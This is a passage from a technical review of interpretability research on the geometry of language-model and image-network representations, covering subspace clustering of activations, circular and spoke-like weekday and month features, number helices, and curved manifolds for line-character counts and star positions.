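with one part in each of the K subspaces and a remainder perpendicular to all of them. The method therefore assumes a union of subspaces when it learns the concepts and a sum of subspaces when it applies them.

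This method uses the last hidden layer of networks whose only remaining steps are averaging over positions and applying a linear classifier. Apart from a constant, the score for a class is the dot product of the averaged vector with a weight vector $w$. Each concept contributes $\phi^l\cdot w$, and these contributions add up exactly to this dot product, so the method needs no separate attribution step.

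The split is unique only if the subspaces are independent, which is a stronger condition than the pairwise disjointness Vielhaben and colleagues assume. Independence is still likely with a few concepts of about 44 dimensions in a space of 2,048.

To measure how much of the classifier the concepts cover, they define the completeness

$$\eta = 1 - \frac{\|w^\perp\|^2}{\|w\|^2},$$

where $w^\perp$ is the part of the weight vector perpendicular to every concept. The table shows what it took to reach a completeness of 0.5 in a ResNet50, averaged over ten ImageNet classes. The approximate total is the product of the two averages before it, and the angle is the root mean square of the principal angles between two concepts.

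| Method | Concepts | Dimensions per concept | Approximate total dimensions | Angle between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse subspace clustering | 4.8 | 44.2 | 212 | 68° |
| k-means, then PCA on each cluster | 2.7 | 74.7 | 202 | 48° |
| PCA directions | 146.7 | 1 | 147 | 90° |

Vielhaben and colleagues emphasize that PCA needs 30 times as many concepts as subspace clustering. Subspace clustering therefore gives a person fewer things to inspect, but it doesn't describe the classifier more compactly, because PCA needs fewer dimensions in total. Vielhaben and colleagues acknowledge that a low number of concepts isn't enough by itself, because one very large concept could cover everything. They prefer subspace clustering to k-means because it finds concepts that are easier to tell apart in images.

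They repeated the test of removing concepts, and accuracy again fell fastest with sparse subspace clustering, ahead of k-means and ACE. With PCA, only the first removal had much effect. The same happened when they rotated the subspaces from sparse subspace clustering to be perpendicular to one another. PCA may therefore have done poorly more because its directions are perpendicular than because its concepts are one-dimensional. Related parts of an object, such as a dog's head and its fur, may need subspaces at smaller angles to each other.

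### When a layer preserves clusters

Clusters in a network's activations could already exist in its input. *Some Neural Networks Inherently Preserve Subspace Clustering Structure* (Rupashree, Baskar and Pimentel-Alarcón, 2026) proves that a layer preserves such clusters under certain conditions. The theorem is about clusters in the original data, not features the network learns, and a layer that copied its input would preserve those clusters perfectly.

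Suppose the columns of a matrix $X^\star$ are n inputs from several independent subspaces whose dimensions add up to r. Let $P(X^\star)$ be the projection onto the space spanned by the rows of $X^\star$. This is the matrix $VV^\top$ from low-rank subspace clustering, and its entry for two inputs is zero if they come from different subspaces. The layer receives noisy inputs $X = X^\star + Z$ and computes $Y = \sigma(WX)$, where W holds its weights and σ is ReLU. According to PaperNotes, a website that summarizes research papers, the theorem guarantees that no entry of $P(Y)$ differs from the corresponding entry of $P(X^\star)$ by as much as ε/2 if

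$$\delta > \frac{\sqrt{27r}}{\epsilon}\,\max\big(\|Z\|,\ \|WZ\|,\ \|Y - WX\|\big).$$

Here δ is a spectral gap, which is large when the singular values from the subspaces are well separated from the rest. According to PaperNotes, some of its constants need checking against the paper.

The proof bounds the change in P at each of three steps:

1. Adding noise changes P only slightly if the noise is small compared with the gap.
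2. Without noise, multiplying by W doesn't change P at all, provided that W does not collapse any direction that the data uses. The rows of $WX^\star$ are combinations of the rows of $X^\star$ and span the same space. With noise, W must not amplify it too much.
3. ReLU changes P only slightly if it sets few large negative values to zero, which keeps $\|Y - WX\|$ small.

If every nonzero entry of $P(X^\star)$ is larger than ε in absolute value, a threshold of ε/2 recovers the clusters exactly. But these entries are small. For a simulation with 100 points on each of four four-dimensional subspaces, a typical entry within a cluster is about 0.02. With ε at 0.02, the gap has to be about 1,000 times as large as the noise and the change made by ReLU. The guarantee therefore mostly covers layers that are almost linear on the data. If the inputs and weights are all non-negative, ReLU changes nothing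 and the third step is automatic.

In the experiments, small ReLU networks moved toward satisfying the condition during training, even though no term in the objective encouraged it. A three-layer convolutional network and a four-layer transformer did not preserve the input's clusters in this sense, but both still clustered the data accurately by other means. Image and language models mainly use these two architectures, so the theorem has little direct bearing on them.

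Subspace clustering assumes that data lie near low-dimensional subspaces, which is doubtful for photographs. *Geometric Analysis of Nonlinear Manifold Clustering* observes that such subspaces do not model CIFAR and ImageNet images well. *Unsupervised Manifold Linearizing and Clustering* (2023) makes the same point about images of a single handwritten digit. The rise in modularity that Saini and colleagues found suggests that image classifiers build much of their class structure layer by layer.

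### One label per patch

A single label is more plausible for a small region of an image than for a token, whose features all share one activation. On a 14-by-14 grid, a position often falls mainly on one object part, such as a wheel or a window, and other parts occupy other positions. Restricting the images to one class also limits the number of different parts.

Most of the evidence for this is indirect. The concept maps of Vielhaben and colleagues often mark recognizable parts that recur across classes. When the researchers found concepts separately for four kinds of vehicle, the wheel subspaces were close to one another and far from the background subspaces. A wheel concept from one class also marked wheels in images of the other vehicle classes.

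Even image activations fit the method imperfectly. It discards outliers before clustering, and the concepts it found in the final block of a ResNet50 combined several parts, such as a van's body, its windows and the buildings behind it. Vectors in later layers depend on larger areas of the image, so each vector is less likely to represent only one part.

An average of 44 dimensions per concept also suggests that a part label covers many features. Patches of a shirt can differ in color, texture and lighting, and their vectors may be sums of features for all of these. Clustering would then find only the large subspace that contains all these features, as with the sums of a day and a month. A shirt subspace would therefore combine several features, unlike the weekday plane, which represents only one.

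In *Beyond Scalars*, a later study of image transformers, Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024) treat concepts as curved manifolds rather than flat subspaces. They also replace strict labels by giving each vector a degree of membership in every concept. They argue that it is hard to verify whether concepts are linear, and that assuming the wrong shape distorts the measured distance between a vector and a concept.

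In language models, some researchers have clustered vectors that are more likely than token activations to have a single label. *PaCE* (2024) uses the elastic net to sort 10,000 concept vectors from LLaMA-2-13b into 200 clusters. Each vector stands for one concept from a prepared list, so the concepts are already separated before the clustering. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies K-subspaces to an SAE's decoder directions instead of token activations, because the geometry of the decoder directions shows which latents write to similar subspaces.

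## Days and months arranged in circles

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle in real language models in 2024 by clustering the decoder directions of SAEs. They also showed that moving an activation around the circle changes the model's answers. Since then, researchers have disagreed about whether models use the circle to calculate and whether anything lies between its seven days.

### Circles in small networks

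Earlier circles came from small networks that researchers had trained only on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number m. Finding the day five days after Thursday is a problem of this kind, with m = 7. In 2022, Liu and colleagues found that the networks that generalized well had arranged the numbers in a circle. Nanda, Zhong and their colleagues then worked out how such networks compute the answer. In the "clock" algorithm, a network adds the angles θ and φ of the two numbers, using identities such as

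$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\sin\varphi.$$

A full turn brings the angle back to where it started, so the network doesn't have to calculate a remainder separately. The "pizza" algorithm instead first adds the two arrows, which gives an arrow on the line halfway between them.

These networks were trained only on arithmetic, so they are weak evidence about models trained on ordinary text. Yedidia found in 2023 that GPT-2's vectors for token positions form a helix, but a token's position is not a concept the model has to extract from the text.

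### Clustering decoder directions

Engels and colleagues expected a large SAE to learn many decoder directions spread around the weekday circle. The sparsity penalty grows with the number of active directions, and this arrangement would let the SAE represent each point with just one nearby direction. Neighboring directions would have high cosine similarity, so a chain of neighbors would link even opposite directions.

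They checked this on artificial data. An SAE with ten latents, trained on points from one circle, did spread its decoder directions around the circle. In another test, every point lay on one of two circles in perpendicular planes, and clustering the decoder directions recovered both planes. However, no point was the sum of a point from each circle, so the test left out the main difficulty with real activations.

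For language models, the method has three steps:

1. Cluster the decoder directions by cosine similarity.
2. For each cluster, run the SAE on many activations, set all latents outside the cluster to zero and let the decoder rebuild each activation from the rest. Skip activations for which no latent in the cluster is active.
3. Apply PCA to the rebuilt activations, then look for shapes by eye or compute the separability and mixture indices.

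The second step lets the method handle activations that are sums of several features' contributions. If the SAE has separated the features well, the rebuilt activation contains the weekday's contribution but not those of the language or the topic.

Engels and colleagues used spectral clustering to sort about 25,000 decoder directions from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters, and inspected about half of the clusters by hand. Three of these contained circles that showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century in order. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured intensity, and the circle's radius grew with it, so the whole shape is more like a three-dimensional cone.

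The indices agreed fairly well with manual inspection. Engels and colleagues multiplied the separability index by one minus the mixture index and ranked all 1,000 clusters by the result. The days cluster ranked 9th, months 28th and years 15th. Another way of combining the indices ranked them 8th, 105th and 12th, so the rank of the months cluster depends heavily on the formula.

The SAEs for Mistral 7B, a larger model, had 65,536 decoder directions each, too many for spectral clustering. So Engels and colleagues linked each direction to the two most similar ones, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected piece as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters at layer 8. They inspected about 2,000 of these and again found circles for days and months, but nothing else that was clearly irreducible.

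A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°, so evenly spaced directions in a plane stay connected only if there are at least six of them. If an SAE covers a plane with four directions 90° apart, the method puts each direction in its own cluster and misses the feature. Engels and colleagues suggested combining cosine similarity with a measure of which latents are active together. Later work has given more reason to doubt cosine similarity as a rule for grouping latents.

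They were also unsure why so few interpretable multidimensional features appeared. They might have failed to understand some of the high-scoring clusters, the clustering might have missed features, or most multidimensional features might need more than two dimensions. There may also be few such features to find.

### Changing the day inside the model

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". They made 49 weekday problems from seven starting days and seven durations, and 144 month problems from 12 starting months and 12 durations.

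| Model | Correct weekday problems, of 49 | Correct month problems, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing would get about 7 of the day problems and 12 of the month problems right, so GPT-2 can't solve them even though it has the circles. A circle alone is therefore not evidence that a model does the calculation.

The main experiment changed the starting day inside Llama and Mistral. Let x be the activation on the day's token at some layer, and let W be a matrix whose rows are the top five principal components over all the prompts. Least squares then gives a 2-by-5 matrix P for which $PWx$ is as close as possible to the day's point on a unit circle. To switch to a day whose point is c, Engels and colleagues replaced x with

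$$x^* = \bar{x} + W^\top P^{+}\,(c - PW\bar{x}),$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation over the prompts and $P^{+}$, the pseudoinverse of P, turns a point in the plane back into five coordinates. Everything outside the plane takes its average value, so no other part of that activation can still carry the old day.

They measured the original answer's logit, its score before conversion to a probability, minus the logit of the answer for the new day. A negative difference means that the new answer now has the higher logit. They compared changing the circle with three baselines: replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day, replacing only its top five principal components, and replacing the whole activation with the average. In early layers, changing the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from the new prompt, and usually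 a larger effect than replacing the five components. However, the five-component baseline left the rest of the activation unchanged, so part of the circle's advantage may come from replacing the rest with its average. The effect shrank around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the starting day to the final token.

None of these baselines tests whether a single direction would be enough. Engels and colleagues got better evidence by moving the activation in layer 5 of Mistral to a grid of points inside and outside the circle. The model's top answer depended on the point's angle around the circle. If the model used only one direction in the plane, its answers would form parallel bands instead.

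The plane found by clustering the SAE's decoder directions worked nearly as well as the fitted one. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average logit difference was −2.01 with a circle fitted in the SAE plane and −2.58 with the probe fitted on five principal components. The SAE probe also transferred much better across layers. When Engels and colleagues applied both layer-8 probes to layer 6, the SAE probe still gave −2.32, while the other gave 0.029 and no longer made the model prefer the new answer. The clustering used no labels or arithmetic prompts, so this is good evidence that it found a plane the model uses.

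### Adding without turning the circle

Engels and colleagues also found the answers arranged in a circle. They took Mistral's layer 25 activations on the final token and subtracted everything that a regression on the starting day and the duration could explain. The remainder formed a clear circle, with the answers in order. They suggested that the model might be using something like the clock or pizza algorithm.

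*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses a different method for the same kind of problem. For "six months after August", the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and only later converts 14 into February.

To locate the addition, Feucht and colleagues searched for subspaces in which swapping in the contents from another prompt changes the answer in a predictable way. For example, swapping in the part that holds the month from a prompt about October should change the answer to "two months after April" from June to December. The addition takes place on the final token in the MLP of layer 18 (the part of the layer that processes each token separately). Just before this MLP, swaps of the starting day or month and of the duration succeeded between 93% and 99% of the time. Just after it, swaps of the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points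 less often, and it became possible to swap the answer instead. The best subspaces for days and months had eight dimensions, the most they tried for those tasks.

If the model computed the answer by rotating the weekday circle, a circle should be present on the final token at layer 18. Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find one on that token until layers 22 to 25. The circle was present on the token that names the starting day, as Engels and colleagues had reported.

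Swapping activations between tasks shows more directly what the model computes. When Feucht and colleagues moved the layer-18 activations for "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Over 60% of these swaps gave the expected sum, counting answers that were 100 too high. Sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although both correspond to September. When the model had answered a month problem wrongly, 63% of the swaps still gave the correct sum, so it had often added correctly and then chosen the wrong month.

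The model's mistakes fit this account. With durations of up to 24 months, it was right every time when the answer fell in the same year, but only 55% of the time when the count ran past December. For weekdays, the figures were 95% within the week and 65% past Sunday. A rotation would work equally well in both cases, because a circle has no first or last month.

Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons write to planes in which the sum goes around a circle once every 2, 5, 10 or more units, whether the problem is about months, weekdays or plain numbers. So the calculation uses circles, but their periods suit decimal numbers, and there is no special plane for a cycle of 7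 or 12.

The results are least consistent for weekdays. Swaps between weekdays and numbers worked best when Monday counted as 5, while steering with the number circles worked best when Saturday counted as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they do not understand how the model numbers the days. They also studied only one model and did not work out how it converts a sum back into a day.

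Their findings are compatible with the interventions of Engels and colleagues, which changed the circle on the token for the starting day. Later layers can get the starting day from that circle, even if the addition happens elsewhere and in another form. But the findings undermine the inference that a model must use a circle to add days because it represents them in one.

### Steering around the circle

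If the circle represents a continuous quantity, such as time, the points between two days should also have a meaning. Engels and colleagues tested this with phrases like "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30 of Mistral, "very early" moved a day's activation toward the previous day, and "very late" moved it toward the next one. In the layer-8 clusters, tokens for "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and tokens for "winter" lay between December and January.

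Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested the space between the days by steering. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 49 weekday problems and recorded the activation on the last token at layer 28. Averaging the activations by correct answer gave seven points, and they fitted a smooth closed curve through them. To move from one day's point $h_0$ to another's $h_1$, they compared two paths,

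$$(1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big),$$

as t goes from 0 to 1. The path on the left is a straight line. In the path on the right, u is a position along the curve and s converts it to an activation, so the path never leaves the curve.

They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs, in this case the probabilities of the seven days and of all other tokens together. The Hellinger distance between two sets of probabilities p and q is

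$$d(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\big\|\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q}\big\|.$$

Distances along the activation curve correlated with distances along the output curve at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. The correlations were 0.89 and 0.53 for straight-line distances between activations.

Steering along the curve moved the probability through the days in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. When steering followed the straight line, which cuts through the inside of the circle, the probability could jump between days that are not neighbors. The outputs along the curve were also closer to those the model produces without steering. A score that adds up the distance from these natural outputs along the path was 0.34 for the curve and 0.93 for the line. Conversely, when Wurgaft and colleagues searched for activations that would move the output smoothly from day to day, the path they found followed the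 activation curve much more closely than a straight line did.

This is a good reason to steer along the curve, but it does not show that the points between days have their own meaning. A smooth change from Tuesday to Wednesday could just be a changing mixture of the two answers. Goodfire, an interpretability company whose researchers took part in the study, describes the natural outputs as seven clusters in a rough circle.

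### Seven spokes

*Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) argues that the arcs between the days are empty. It builds on earlier work showing that small changes to a natural activation often have little effect on later layers, while the same changes to an unnatural one have more. If natural activations occurred all around the circle, sensitivity to such changes should be about the same everywhere on it.

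They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", fitted the same kind of curve to activations on the weekday token at layer 2, and moved the activation around the curve in equal steps. The output changed little near each day and rapidly between days, making seven jumps in all. They also computed the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the layer-28 activation at the end of the sentence with respect to the layer-2 activation. Its overall size had seven minima, one at each day, which extended inward and outward from the circle like the spokes of a wheel.

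The table shows the ratio of the later activation's sensitivity between days to its sensitivity at the days themselves, for each direction of change.

| Model | Along the circle | Toward or away from its center | All directions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.71 | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.39 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 0.98 | 1.01 |

The large differences along the circle are the weaker evidence that the arcs are unnatural, because any model that sorts its input into seven days has to switch from one day to the next somewhere and will be sensitive there. The extra sensitivity in other directions is harder to explain this way, but it is only 12% overall in Llama and absent in GPT-2 XL.

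Gupta and colleagues checked whether the pattern was a side effect of seven words competing in the output. They chose sentences after which the weekdays had a total probability of about 2% as the next token, compared with 74% in the arithmetic prompts. Removing the weekday tokens from the output made the effect smaller, but seven peaks remained. The pattern also appeared in random sets of other tokens. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows exactly why natural activations are less sensitive, which limits what one can conclude from sensitivity alone.

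### Why the layer matters

Wurgaft and colleagues chose layer 28 of 32 so that the model would have finished computing the answer's geometry. A small step in the activation that close to the output leads almost directly to a small step in the logits. A change at layer 2 passes through many more layers, which can suppress differences near a day and amplify them between days. Gupta and colleagues found that the contrast grew steadily from layer 3 to layer 31.

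They also ran the arithmetic prompts from the earlier study and reproduced both results. Steering the weekday token at layer 2 produced stepwise changes, and steering the last token at layer 28 produced a smooth change. The two interventions differ in content as well as layer, since the weekday token holds the day in the question and the last token holds the day in the answer. Steering the weekday token worked about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and not at all by layer 22, whereas steering the last token never worked before layer 18. This matches where Feucht and colleagues located the addition.

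The two studies therefore agree on the measurements. Moving along the late curve shifts the output gradually from one day to the next. The early layers are a better test of the claim that the model represents a continuous range of times, because later layers still have to interpret the activations there.

### What could lie between two days

If the circle of days represented time continuously, a later hour would move the activation part of the way toward the next day. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" with 22 different hours. Later hours moved the activation toward the next day, as Engels and colleagues had seen, but by at most 6.3°. Neighboring days were 44° to 60° apart, so on a continuous circle twelve hours would correspond to roughly 26°. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

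The model stores the hour almost entirely outside the weekday plane. The main direction for clock time was 88° from the plane, and 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside it. Steering confirmed this, since moving the weekday token halfway to the next or previous day in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A step of the same length along an off-circle direction, from "early" to "late", moved the prediction 1.1 hours later, and the reverse step moved it 1.8 hours earlier.

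Uncertainty between two days moved activations toward the center rather than into the arcs. Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels of preference between the days. As the preference weakened, activations moved inward along the spoke of one of the two days. At an even split, they were 21% to 27% closer to the center than when the sentence named one day with certainty, but no further from the nearest spoke. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty gave the same pattern, although the groups were hard to separate for neighboring days, whose spokes are closest together.

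Natural text is the broadest test, but its results need more interpretation. Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 web-page excerpts, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday, and analyzed about two-thirds of them. At first the activations for each day were widely scattered, typically 0.65 circle radii from that day's average. Neighboring days are only 0.90 radii apart, so the raw points do not leave the arcs between days empty.

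They then replaced the last word of every excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, and seven separate clusters appeared.

The subtraction removes anything that the context adds equally to all seven days. It would not remove movement along the circle, because that movement points in a different direction for each day. If a context turned all seven days by 20°, their average would stay roughly where it was, and the turn would still be visible after the subtraction. The clusters are therefore evidence that context rarely moves a day along the circle. The scatter in the raw activations would be expected if activations are sums of features and the other features are not quite perpendicular to the weekday plane.

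The test covers only tokens that name one of the seven days, so it could not have detected the "weekend" point that Engels and colleagues saw between Saturday and Sunday. But that point could be an eighth discrete state, so it alone does not show that the circle is continuous.

### Seven rays in one plane

If the circle is discrete, there is less reason to call the weekday a two-dimensional feature. Olah's check was whether a model represents anything between the days, and for weekdays it now seems that models mostly don't. Seven exact points already count as a mixture under the strict definition of Engels and colleagues. Spokes make it more natural to split the feature by day, because each spoke is a line that holds a single day.

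The mixture index is less strict, and its score for seven points on a circle is much closer to its score for a continuous circle than to its score for a one-hot code. The seven days share two dimensions, so no choice of axes gives each day its own coordinate. But we can't tell from the shape alone whether the days form one two-dimensional feature or seven correlated one-dimensional ones, as *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* showed with artificial months.

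The interventions on the circle do not require it to be continuous. Two coordinates are enough to change the starting day from any of the seven to any other, and the angle between the days determines the answer. Subspace clustering does not require a filled circle either, because self-expression can link seven points in a plane. A search for planes could therefore find the weekdays, but finding their plane does not show that every angle in it represents a value.

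Continuity may also be unusually hard to find with weekdays, because language has seven names for days and few words for anything in between. Gupta and colleagues make this point and suggest repeating their tests on a concept that varies continuously, such as color.

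## Numbers, character counts and star positions

Numbers, character counts and positions in the night sky take many more values than the seven days of the week. Researchers found shapes for all three using labels instead of clustering. They recorded activations for which they knew the quantity's value, then fitted a shape to those activations. Labels remove the need to sort activations into subspaces, but they only help with quantities that someone has thought to look for.

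### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. In GPT-J, the activations for numbers had one component that grew steadily from 0 to 99 and others that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They therefore modeled the activation for a number a as $h_a = C\,B(a)$, where linear regression supplies the matrix C and B(a) lists

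$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100.$$

With a single period, this curve is a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. With all four periods, it has a circle for each period and one straight direction. The circle with period 10 encodes the last digit, since 7, 17 and 27 fall on the same point of that circle. The sine with period 2 is zero for every whole number, so the numbers occupy at most eight dimensions.

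Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use this curve. They gave a model a problem such as 30 + 5 and replaced the activation on the first number with the fitted point for another number, such as 42. They then measured how much the logit of the new answer, 47, rose. The table gives the largest average rise at any layer of GPT-J for several kinds of replacement.

| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Helix without the straight direction | Principal components | Polynomial |
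|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |

The polynomial has as many terms as the helix, so flexibility alone doesn't explain why the helix works well for addition and subtraction. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect. For multiplication and division, principal components did better than the helix, so the model probably represents something about numbers that the helix doesn't capture.

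Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by the clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads, which move information between tokens, bring the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b there, and later layers turn it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that adds the angles, and the helix for a + b had less effect in Llama than in the other two models.

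### Comparing candidate shapes

A shape can fit the activations well even if another shape fits better. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared six shapes in the same three models, using activations on the equals sign at the end of addition and multiplication problems. They scored each shape by its marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over all the ways of orienting and scaling the shape. This average penalizes shapes that are more flexible than necessary to fit the data.

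A ribbon or a torus won all 338 comparisons that had a clear winner. A ribbon is a helix whose radius changes with the value, and a torus combines two circles with different periods. This refines the earlier result more than it contradicts it, since the ordinary helix is a special case of a ribbon. None of the candidates had four periods, so the comparisons did not test Kantamneni and Tegmark's full curve.

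Kumar and colleagues also tested whether each shape belongs to the quantity in question. In 23 × 17 = 391, the final 1 follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a shape for the last digit may really be a shape for that product. They removed the subspaces of such related quantities and fitted the shapes again. They called a shape owned if its advantage over a plain cubic curve grew, and inherited otherwise. Only 19% of 1,330 shapes were owned. The remaining 81% probably overstates how many shapes belong to something else, because a shape that remains clearly visible but loses some of its advantage still counts as inherited.

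Two of their other results matter more for subspace methods. Most pairs of quantities had subspaces that were closer together than expected by chance, which is bad for any method that relies on well-separated subspaces. Removing the directions of the fitted shape, at most five, lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average. Removing the whole subspace identified using the labels, which typically had nine dimensions, lowered it by 12.6 points, so the fitted shape accounts for only part of what the model uses.

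### Counting the characters in a line

When text has a fixed line width, a language model has to predict a line break if the next word won't fit. Its input doesn't include token lengths, so it has to work out how many characters are already on the current line. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer-2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150.

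The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95% of their variance. A linear probe still predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985 after layer 1, so a successful linear probe is not evidence that a quantity lies on a line.

Removing the curve's subspace strongly affected the prediction of line breaks but had little effect on other tokens. Gurnee and colleagues also changed the character count within the six dimensions where "aluminum" was too long to fit on the line, and this changed whether the model broke the line there.

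The model finds the end of a line by comparing the curve for the current line's character count with a second curve. Line-break tokens carry this second curve, which represents the width of the line they end. An attention head applies one linear map to the current token and another to each earlier token, then takes dot products to determine where to attend. Before these maps, the count and width vectors have cosines of at most about 0.25. In some heads, the maps align the curves with a small shift, so that each count has a cosine close to 1 with a slightly larger width. These heads attend to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever its width.

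This would not work if counts and widths lay on straight lines. The dot product would then be proportional to count times width, which keeps growing instead of peaking where the two nearly match.

A single attention head's output doesn't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model uses several heads with different shifts. Their outputs add up to a curve that lies mostly in two dimensions and has a different point for each number of remaining characters. Near the end of the model, this number and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that are too long.

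Gurnee and colleagues first studied the task with probes but made little progress because they did not know which quantities to look for. They found what to look for in a learned dictionary of directions, similar to an SAE, which contained ten units that each responded to a range of counts. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports SAE latents with similar hill-shaped responses in open models.

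### Training a model toward the helix

If the curve matters for line breaking, making it more regular might improve the model. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* using Llama-3.1-8B, in which three principal components capture 96.8% of the variance between counts. They trained a small set of added weights to pull the average activation for each count toward its place on a perfect helix. The training objective did not include the model's predictions.

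| | Average line-break error, in characters | Variance explained by a perfect helix |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.5 | 69% |
| Trained toward the helix | 7.3 | 93% |
| Trained on correct line breaks | 4.6 | 73% |

When they copied the helix coordinates from either trained model into the original one, the error fell only to 12.9. Copying activations in a different low-dimensional subspace, or from later layers, recovered much more of the improvement. The same happened when they trained the model toward regular number circles for month arithmetic. Training raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%, but copying only the circles' coordinates raised it only to 37.3%.

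The helix is part of the computation, since removing its three components from the original model sharply increased the error. But most of the improvement from training was outside the subspace found using the labels.

### Stars on a sphere

In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) looked for a feature whose values form a surface. They put the names of 188 objects (85 bright stars, the 88 constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and clusters) into 25 prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is". For each of seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters, they predicted each object's position on a unit sphere from the top eight principal components of the activations, using a linear regression fitted to all the other objects.

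In six of the seven models, the best layers explained 65% to 85% of the variance, with median errors of 12° to 21°. Random guessing would give a median error of 90°. A linear map with only eight inputs has limited capacity to memorize 187 objects, so these results are good evidence of a roughly spherical arrangement. The errors are still large compared with a typical constellation, which has a radius of 10° to 15°.

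In the distances between activations, Berdnikov and Liokumovich found no sign of the jump from 360° back to 0° longitude that would appear if the model stored the sky as a flat map. The sphere almost disappeared from the top eight components when the prompts were about an object's age or discoverer instead of its neighbors.

### One value in many dimensions

A shape's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. Its linear dimension is the dimension of the smallest subspace that contains it. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of one and a linear dimension of two, while a sphere has an intrinsic dimension of two and a linear dimension of three. The curve for character counts also has an intrinsic dimension of one, but its linear dimension is at least six.

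The extra dimensions help a model to distinguish values. Suppose a model represents the 24 hours of the day by vectors of length 1. On a circle, neighboring hours are only 0.26 apart. Longer vectors would increase this distance, but transformers repeatedly rescale their activations, which limits the use of length. The alternative is to add harmonics: a plane in which the point goes around twice a day, another in which it goes around three times, and so on. With K harmonics of equal size, the hour at angle θ has the vector

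$$\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\,(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos 2\theta,\ \sin 2\theta,\ \dots,\ \cos K\theta,\ \sin K\theta).$$

The last column of the table gives the chance that an hour ends up closer to a given neighbor than to its original position after noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 is added in every direction.

| Harmonics | Linear dimensions | Cosine between neighboring hours | Distance between them | Chance of confusion |
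|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 19% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 9% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 3% |
| 4 | 8 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 1% |
| 6 | 12 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.1% |

More dimensions allow a longer curve. With three harmonics, the curve is 2.2 times as long as the circle, although every point is still at distance 1 from the origin. With 11 harmonics, all the hours are nearly equally far apart, as in a one-hot code, so the distances hardly reflect their order. Gurnee and colleagues see the curve for character counts as a compromise between using few dimensions and keeping counts distinguishable.

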